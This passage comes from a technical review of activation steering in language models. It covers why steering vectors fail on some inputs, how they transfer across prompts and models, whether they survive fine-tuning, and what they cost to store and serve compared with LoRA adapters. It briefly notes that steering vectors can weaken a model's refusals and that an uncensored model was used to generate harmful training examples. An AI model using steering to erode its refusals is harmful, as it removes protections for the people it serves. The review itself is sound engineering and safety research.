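Fan and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict the outcome from the activations at the first few tokens. On concepts absent from its training data, it scored about 0.7 on macro-F1, a measure that weighs the three outcomes equally and is 1 for perfect predictions. It recognised 87% to 93% of over-steered answers but often mistook successful ones for under-steered ones. A search guided by the classifier for the best strength for each prompt found a successful answer almost as often as trying every strength. The search still needs a judge to identify successful answers, so it can't by itself guarantee a good strength for a new prompt.

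The wrong intervention strength explains why a concept is missing or the text breaks down, but not the downward slopes that Tan and colleagues found. They measured those slopes over a range of strengths, so on such inputs a stronger intervention generally made the result worse.

The direction is a more likely cause. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, found that a small part of a CAA vector can do much of the damage. They looked for directions in which a slight change to the vector has a large and erratic effect. For this they used the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that measures how sharply the probability of a suitable first token curves as the vector changes. Its eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, e₁, e₂ and so on, are the most sensitive directions. The method removes the vector's components along the top 15:

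v′ = v − Σᵢ (eᵢ·v) eᵢ

Suppose that v is (1, 5) and the only sensitive direction is (1, 0). Moving one unit in this direction changes the preference by +20 on some inputs and −20 on others, while each unit along the second dimension always adds 2. Adding the original vector changes the preference by +30 or −10, depending on the input. Adding the cleaned vector, (0, 5), changes it by +10 every time. The two vectors are nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.98.

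In the three models that Azizi and colleagues tested, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the sensitive part made up only 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length. Used alone, it pushed 53% to 100% of inputs the wrong way, depending on the model, layer and behaviour. The cleaned vector did better than plain CAA in all 25 comparisons of generated text. However, Azizi and colleagues computed each CAA vector from only 20 pairs of examples, so their vectors were probably noisier than Braun's, and cleaning might help less with more data.

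More training data alone does not seem to make steering vectors reliable. Braun found that about 150 pairs were enough for a stable vector on most behaviours. He also tried seven kinds of training prompt, some with instructions or worked examples. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07 across prompt types, but no type was clearly the best. The vectors from each type still pushed 29% to 43% of inputs the wrong way.

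Braun concludes that the problem is the linear form, because adding one constant vector is too simple a change for some behaviours. *WAQS* (2026) cites several recent papers that reach a similar view from geometry. They model concepts as curved surfaces, on which the right direction depends on the activation's current position.

Poor results from averaged vectors don't show that every fixed vector would fail. In the image-model experiments, fitted constant vectors did far better than averaged ones. *Steering by Influence* (2026) also treats the direction as the problem. It describes contrastive vectors as coarse and noisy, and gives some training data more weight than others.

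Braun tested other directions only for separating activations, not for steering. Classifiers could separate the two kinds of answer with little or no overlap, even for a behaviour that was hard to steer. This is weaker evidence for a better steering direction than it sounds, because he fitted each classifier to 1,000 activations with 4,096 dimensions and measured the separation on the same activations. With more dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can almost always separate two groups, even if the labels are random.

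A clearer test would train the best possible fixed vector for a behaviour and count the inputs on which the behaviour still shifts the wrong way. If there are many, the problem is the use of a fixed vector. Gurgurov and colleagues' gates improved results even on single targets without changing the averaged directions, which is some indirect evidence that the form of the intervention matters.

### New prompts and new models

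Developers usually compute a vector with one kind of prompt and use it with many others. Tan and colleagues tested this by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, either in the user's message or in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). Behaviours that were easy to steer with the original prompts mostly stayed easy, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, where 1 would mean the behaviours kept exactly the same order. On average, though, the effects were smaller with the new prompts, especially for Qwen.

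Steering vectors tended to transfer better between prompts on which the unsteered model already behaved similarly, though this relationship was weak. This pattern is inconvenient for developers, who mostly want to steer a model towards things it would not otherwise do.

A vector made for one model generally can't be used in another, since the two models' activations can have different lengths and meanings. The method may carry over, or the knowledge of which behaviours it suits. Tan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.77 between how easily behaviours could be steered in Llama and in Qwen. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measured how well concepts line up with a Gemma model's output. This measure correlated with the size of steering effects in a Qwen model (0.85) and a Llama model (0.88).

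These correlations compare behaviours within a model, so they could be high even if steering worked much worse in one model than in the other. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested how well whole methods carry over, using up to 36 models from 14 families with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Two of their three methods try to replace worked examples in the prompt with a vector:

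- **Function vectors:** Average the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts with ten worked examples, add these averages together, and add the sum to the residual stream for a prompt without examples.
- **Task vectors:** Record the residual stream at one layer for a prompt with five worked examples, and substitute it for the stream at that layer in a prompt without examples.

The 11 tasks included finding antonyms, naming capitals and translating words. Da Silva and colleagues compared the vector's accuracy with that of a five-example prompt. The table shows the percentage of model-task combinations in which the vector reached at least a given share of the prompt's accuracy.

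| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | At least 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vectors, tuned | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vectors | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

Tuning the strength and the number of heads avoided many of the failures seen with the default settings. But even with tuning, about a quarter of the combinations did not reach half of the prompt's accuracy. The tuned results are best cases, because they use the highest score from all the settings tried.

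The results also weaken the idea that a few heads control each behaviour. For naming capitals in one Mistral model, the function vector had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, about half of the model's heads. Translation from English also needed more heads than the other tasks.

The third method, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual by comparing the model's token probabilities at the last layer with those at an earlier one. On TruthfulQA, it raised the accuracy of the original Llama-7B from 26% to 32%. Of the other nine models, only Pythia clearly improved, and Qwen 2-72B fell from 44% to 39%.

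Da Silva and colleagues looked for architectural differences that could explain the results but found no clear pattern. They did not test CAA or trained vectors, so their failure rates don't apply to those methods. But most steering papers test only a few models, which can be misleading, as with DoLa, whose original study used only the first generation of Llama.

### Training a model after steering it

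A developer may store a steering edit in a model's weights and later fine-tune the model for another purpose. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested whether the edit keeps working, using five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One of their two targets was brevity. They found a direction d, of length 1, by contrasting prompts that asked for brief answers with prompts that led to long ones. They then changed the matrices that write to the residual stream:

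W′ = W + a(ddᵀW)

Like Steer2Edit, this multiplies what a matrix already writes along d, here by 1 + a, so it can strengthen brevity only where the model already writes something in that direction.

Glass and colleagues then trained all the weights of each edited model, using either supervised training on example answers from a general instruction dataset or reinforcement learning with scores from a model that rates answers. The table gives the average length, in tokens, of answers to 300 questions that each included a request to be brief.

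| Model | Original | Steered | Steered, then supervised training | Steered, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama 3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |

After reinforcement learning, all five models kept at least 95% of the reduction in length. The steered models averaged 59.4 tokens, compared with 95.9 for unsteered models given the same training, so the training alone doesn't explain the short answers. After supervised training, the three Llama models were still at least as brief as before, but Qwen kept only 29% of the reduction and SOLAR kept none.

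Yet fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the edit across all the experiments, so the models must have returned to longer answers in some other way. For instance, a later layer could learn to respond less to the brevity direction. A developer therefore has to test the model's answers again, because inspecting the edited weights won't show whether a behaviour has survived.

An earlier version of the study, *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, concludes that steering persists unless the training data contradict it. The second target fits this explanation, since the supervised data opposed that behaviour more directly and most of the steering effect disappeared on average. The brevity results fit less well, because all five models were trained on the same kind of data but only two lost the effect. The two kinds of training also used different data and settings, so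 the experiment does not show that reinforcement learning preserves steering better in general.

A developer who keeps the vector separate and adds it at run time partly avoids this problem. Training can't alter the vector, but it can change the activations to which the developer adds it. Herbster and colleagues' honesty direction still worked after harmful fine-tuning. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, however, steering against stereotypes suppressed stereotyped outputs as intended in models with only their original training, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned models. It is therefore safest to test a vector again after any further training and recompute it if necessary.

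### Whether adapters fail less often

An adapter has one clear advantage in principle, because its effect depends on the input. But training only lowers the average error on the training examples, so an adapter can make some answers worse.

Ostermann and colleagues rate steering as reliable as LoRA. That rating is hard to reconcile with contrastive activation addition (CAA) vectors that have the opposite of the intended effect on a third of inputs.

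In experiments that gave vectors and adapters the same data, Gröger and colleagues' trained vectors matched LoRA on average, but Kunda and colleagues' derived vectors scored far below merged adapters. The results may differ because Gröger and colleagues trained their vectors directly. Average scores can't show how many individual inputs an adapter shifts in the wrong direction.

Contrastive weight steering allows a comparison of the two on equal terms. A developer fine-tunes one copy of a model on examples of a behaviour and another on examples of its opposite, then subtracts the second copy's weight changes from the first's. If training changes two weights by (0.5, 0.4) in the first copy and by (−0.3, 0.4) in the second, the difference is (0.8, 0). The subtraction cancels the change that both copies share, which might come from the format of the examples. The developer then adds a multiple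 of the difference to the original weights, much as in task arithmetic.

Researchers could use the same pairs of examples to compute a CAA vector, train a fixed vector and train an ordinary LoRA. They could then set all three to the same average effect and count the inputs that each one pushes the wrong way, first on familiar kinds of prompt and then on unfamiliar ones. If the trained vector failed as rarely as the LoRA, the main weakness of CAA would be its averaged direction, which a developer could fix by training the vector instead of switching to adapters.

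## The cost of learning, storing and serving many behaviours

Even if trained vectors proved as reliable as adapters, a developer would need a reason to switch. Vectors take up far less space, but an adapter is already tiny compared with the model it modifies. The saving depends mostly on how many behaviours the developer needs, how often users switch between them, and what the serving software supports.

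### Storage and arithmetic in one model

Take a model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, the dimensions of Llama 2-7B. At 16 bits (two bytes) per number, its weights take up about 13.5 GB. A steering vector for one layer has 4,096 numbers and takes up 8 KB. Offsets for 96 attention heads with 128 numbers each come to 12,288 numbers, or 25 KB. A rank-8 LoRA needs two thin matrices of 8 × 4,096 numbers for each weight matrix it changes. If it changes the query and value matrices in every layer, it has

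2 × 8 × 4,096 × 2 × 32 = 4,194,304

numbers and takes up 8.4 MB, about 1,000 times as much as the single vector.

The methods also differ in how much computation they add per token. A vector already multiplied by its strength requires 4,096 additions. An unmerged LoRA requires one multiplication and one addition per parameter. By the formula Bao and colleagues use, the model itself performs roughly 24 × 4,096² × 32 ≈ 12.9 billion operations per token, excluding attention to earlier tokens.

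| Method | Numbers stored | Size | Extra operations per generated token | Share of the model's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector at one layer | 4,096 | 8 KB | 4,096 | 0.00003% |
| Offsets for 96 heads | 12,288 | 25 KB | 12,288 | 0.0001% |
| Vector and gate at every layer | 262,176 | 524 KB | 0.5 million | 0.004% |
| Rank-8 LoRA, unmerged | 4,194,304 | 8.4 MB | 8.4 million | 0.07% |
| Prompt of 100 tokens | text only | under 1 KB | 53 million | 0.4% |

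None of these shares is large enough to decide anything. Most of the computation a prompt adds comes earlier, when the model reads it. Bao and colleagues estimate that a 100-token prompt accounts for 84% of the arithmetic of reading the input when the user's request has 20 tokens. With a 2,000-token request, the share would be about 5%. They also repeat a warning against calling steering vectors efficient without stating the context length.

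A prompt takes up working memory too. For every token, the model keeps a key and a value vector at each layer so that later tokens can attend to it without recalculating them. In this model, that comes to 2 × 4,096 × 32 numbers, or about 0.5 MB, per token. A 100-token prompt therefore occupies 52 MB, six times as much as the LoRA, although requests that begin with the same prompt can share this memory.

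Training separate gates for each combination uses up much of the saving in storage. With 20 behaviours, the vectors for all layers take up about 5 MB, and gates for each of the 190 pairs add another 100 MB. Twenty LoRAs would need 168 MB. Gates for all 1,140 triples would add about 900 MB, so the vectors and gates together would take up more space than the adapters.

### What learning and testing add

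*Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) divides the computation needed for steering into one-time training, setup for each new concept, and extra work for each token. Fixed vectors add almost no computation per token, but the developer has to repeat the setup for every concept. For an averaged vector, the setup involves recording activations for contrasting examples. For ReFT-r1, the trained vector from AxBench, the setup takes about 666 trillion operations per concept, roughly as many as the example model performs while generating 52,000 tokens.

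Finding a good steering strength can take just as much computation. For example, a search that generates 400 steered answers of 128 tokens each produces about 51,000 tokens. Methods that edit selected components usually also have to find those components first, as *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) points out.

Some methods avoid the setup by having a second network produce the vector from a description of the concept, but this adds computation at run time. *Beyond Steering Vector* reports that with one such method, HyperSteer, processing the prompt took 3.5 times as much computation on a 2-billion-parameter model and 3.2 times as much on a 9-billion-parameter one. The paper's own method needs less computation at the start but adds extra computation for every token.

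The data can take more effort than the computation. Gurgurov and colleagues computed each vector for a behaviour from 900 examples with the behaviour and 900 without it. For most behaviours, they then had a 30-billion-parameter model write 100 example answers for training and testing the gates, and a judge model filtered out the unsuitable ones. For toxic answers and compliance with harmful requests, they needed an uncensored model to write the examples, because the models they wanted to steer refused.

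Training one gate took 248.5 seconds on an A100, averaged over nine models. But the search covered three learning rates and four weights for a penalty that keeps the gate from closing altogether, so training with all 12 settings takes about 50 minutes per behaviour. Trying three learning rates for joint runs raises the time for 190 pairs from about 14 hours to about 43 hours. This is still little compute for a company that runs language models, but it is no longer negligible, and the developer has to repeat the process for each new model.

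Like steering, a LoRA needs examples and a search for good settings, so the 1,000-to-1 storage ratio is a poor guide to the total work involved. A developer who already has several hundred good examples of a behaviour could train an adapter on them directly.

Neither method reduces the amount of testing needed. Ten behaviours form 45 pairs and 120 triples, so collecting 100 test answers for each combination means 16,500 answers, not counting tests for side effects. When Gurgurov and colleagues checked their judge model against larger ones, they had 47,580 graded answers to score again for each steered model. Merged adapters and combined prompts need the same tests, although a developer can notice an obvious contradiction in a prompt before running anything.

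### Serving many adapters from one model

A merged LoRA adds no delay, as *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) notes, but everyone using that copy of the model gets the same behaviour. Serving ten groups of users with ten different merged adapters would require ten copies of the example model, or 135 GB. Wu and colleagues consider merging impractical for this reason for services with many distinct adapters.

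The alternative is to keep one copy of the model and leave the adapters unmerged. Software that serves a model to many users processes their requests in batches, because the processor can then read the weights once and use them for every request. If request i uses adapter i and has the activation hᵢ, the output of a layer is

Whᵢ + Bᵢ(Aᵢhᵢ)

The first term uses the same W for all requests, so the processor can compute it for the whole batch at once. Only the second, much smaller term differs between requests.

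Several systems from 2024 made it practical to serve many adapters on one model. *LoRazor* (2026) credits Punica with specialised code for batches with mixed adapters, S-LoRA with a common pool of memory for adapters and for the keys and values of ongoing conversations, and dLoRA with switching between merged and unmerged adapters depending on demand. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) reports that by 2025 production services had hundreds of adapters sharing one model.

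Most of the remaining difficulty comes from generating answers. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) explains that while the model reads prompts, batches are small, often one to four requests, and the system can load the necessary adapters in advance. During generation the batches are larger, and nobody knows when each answer will end.

If 32 requests to the example model each use a different rank-8 LoRA, the processor has to read 268 MB of adapter weights at every step, about 2% of what it reads for the model. With rank 64, the adapter weights grow to 2.1 GB, or 16%. Thirty-two steering vectors at one layer would take 0.26 MB. So in mixed batches, vectors have a clear advantage over large adapters and a slight one over small adapters.

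Mixing adapters of different ranks also causes delays, because existing systems put small and large adapters in the same batch without allowing for the difference. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters* introduces a system that moves adapters between processors as demand changes. On records of real traffic, it handled up to twice as many requests as earlier systems, cut the wait for the first token by a factor of up to nine, and needed up to 50% fewer processors. *LoRazor* instead stops using an adapter partway through an answer, much as Scalena and colleagues' method reduces steering after the first few tokens.

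### Steering one request in a shared batch

Support for steering is less mature. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, can apply LoRA adapters, but *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues) reported in November 2026 that vLLM had no way to change activations. The paper's plug-in, from IBM, adds one. The operator sets a default vector, layer and strength, and any request can override them.

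Such a plug-in has to track which tokens belong to which request, because vLLM packs the tokens of many requests into one table and runs them through the model together. *vLLM-Lens*, another plug-in, looks up where each request begins and ends in that table and adds the steering vector only to the rows of the request that specified it. Its developers ran it on open models with up to a trillion parameters, but the timings they give for those models are for lie-detection probes rather than steering.

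The delay is much larger than expected from the arithmetic alone. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) built steering into vLLM in *EasySteer* and measured the speed of a 28-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters. They used vectors of zeros, so steering took time without changing the answers. The table shows the percentage loss in tokens per second for answers of up to 128 tokens (short) and up to 2,048 tokens (long).

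| Steering | One request, short | One request, long | Large batch, short | Large batch, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vector, one layer | 10.6 | 13.6 | 10.3 | 4.2 |
| One vector, all layers | 21.3 | 16.2 | 12.3 | 6.5 |
| Three vectors, all layers | 34.4 | 23.0 | 18.9 | 9.4 |

Xu and colleagues call this overhead modest, which is fair for large batches but not for a single user who loses a third of the speed. A few thousand additions can't take that long, so the likely cause is the way the software inserts them. Serving programs normally record the whole sequence of operations for a step and replay it on the graphics processor without involving the main processor. Code that interrupts the sequence at every layer loses some of this benefit, and the slowdown is proportionally larger for a small model because each step is short.

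Results from newer software suggest that the delay is avoidable. *vLLM Hook v1* makes steering part of the recorded sequence, and Ko and colleagues describe the remaining overhead as small. Ko and Chen (2026), in *vLLM.hook*, demonstrated the plug-in on the small model Phi-3-mini, where a run took 2.71 seconds with steering and 2.67 without. The same steering took 25.1 seconds in Hugging Face Transformers, a library many researchers use, so a developer who judged steering by research code would greatly overestimate the time it takes. Blum, Silberstein and David (2026), in *OrigaMI*, report negligible overhead for ten kinds of activation reading and editing, and none measurable when these were installed but switched off.

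None of these tests compares steering vectors with unmerged adapters on the same hardware and traffic, so the difference in delay between them is still uncertain.

Combining behaviours changes the comparison in favour of fixed vectors. If ten of them act at the same layer and the same tokens, the software can add them up once per request,

α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + α₁₀v₁₀

and then apply a single vector. Ten behaviours take no more work per token than one. The extra delay for three vectors in *EasySteer* is therefore partly a matter of implementation. Adapters grow instead. Placing the thin matrices of ten rank-8 LoRAs side by side gives one rank-80 LoRA with exactly the same effect as their sum, but it takes up 84 MB.

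Gates prevent this shortcut, because the strengths are unknown until the model computes each activation. They also make the order of operations matter. Gurgurov and colleagues compute all the gates at a layer before adding any vector. *OrigaMI* applies edits to the same layer in the order the operator lists them, so a second gate could read an activation that the first vector has changed. A developer who moves gated vectors from one program to another should check the order before relying on earlier test results.

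### Who has access to activations

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can use every method in the table. People without that hardware have fewer options, but *NNsight and NDIF* describes a shared service that lets researchers inspect and edit the activations of large open models.

Customers of a closed model normally exchange only text with it, so they can't steer it by adding vectors to its activations. They can write prompts, and they can train an adapter if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service.

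The developers of closed models can steer them. The best-known case is Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demonstration in which Anthropic made Claude mention the Golden Gate Bridge in unrelated answers. Anthropic, not its customers, chose the behaviour and its strength. Blum and colleagues also cite Google's use of probes to detect misuse of its Gemini models, and Anthropic's tests of similar probes on real traffic. Probes only read activations, so neither use is steering, but both companies can evidently access activations while serving customers. Letting customers edit activations would be riskier, because vectors made for harmless purposes can easily weaken refusals.

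Developers can use steering vectors with serving software that doesn't support them, but only if they have access to the model's weights. Any serving program can run a fixed vector stored in a layer's bias, but the vector then affects every user of that copy of the model. Sun and colleagues derive rank-1 weight updates from steering vectors, so a program that serves LoRA adapters could in principle load these updates for individual requests.

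### When the saving is large enough to matter

Suppose a company wants one assistant that always answers briefly. It can merge a LoRA into the weights or store a vector in the bias, and neither adds any delay. For a 13.5 GB model, the vector saves about 8 MB of storage and perhaps some one-time training. Any noticeable difference in quality should matter more than these savings.

Suppose a service has 500 business customers with 20 behaviours each. The 10,000 rank-8 adapters take 84 GB, more than the memory of most single graphics processors, so the service has to keep many of them elsewhere and load them on demand. The same number of single-layer vectors takes 82 MB and can stay in memory permanently. With a vector and a gate at every layer, the total is 5.2 GB, which is still manageable if customers don't also need gates for every combination of behaviours.

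Steering vectors can also save memory and computation when a service switches often between behaviours. If many users ask about the same 2,000-token document, the service can compute its keys and values once, store them in about 1 GB of memory and reuse them. A steering vector that acts only on the tokens after the document leaves those keys and values unchanged. An ordinary LoRA also acts on the document, so each adapter needs its own keys and values, and ten adapters need about 10 GB. The steering vector loses this advantage if it also acts on the document's tokens, as it does when the developer steers the prompt.
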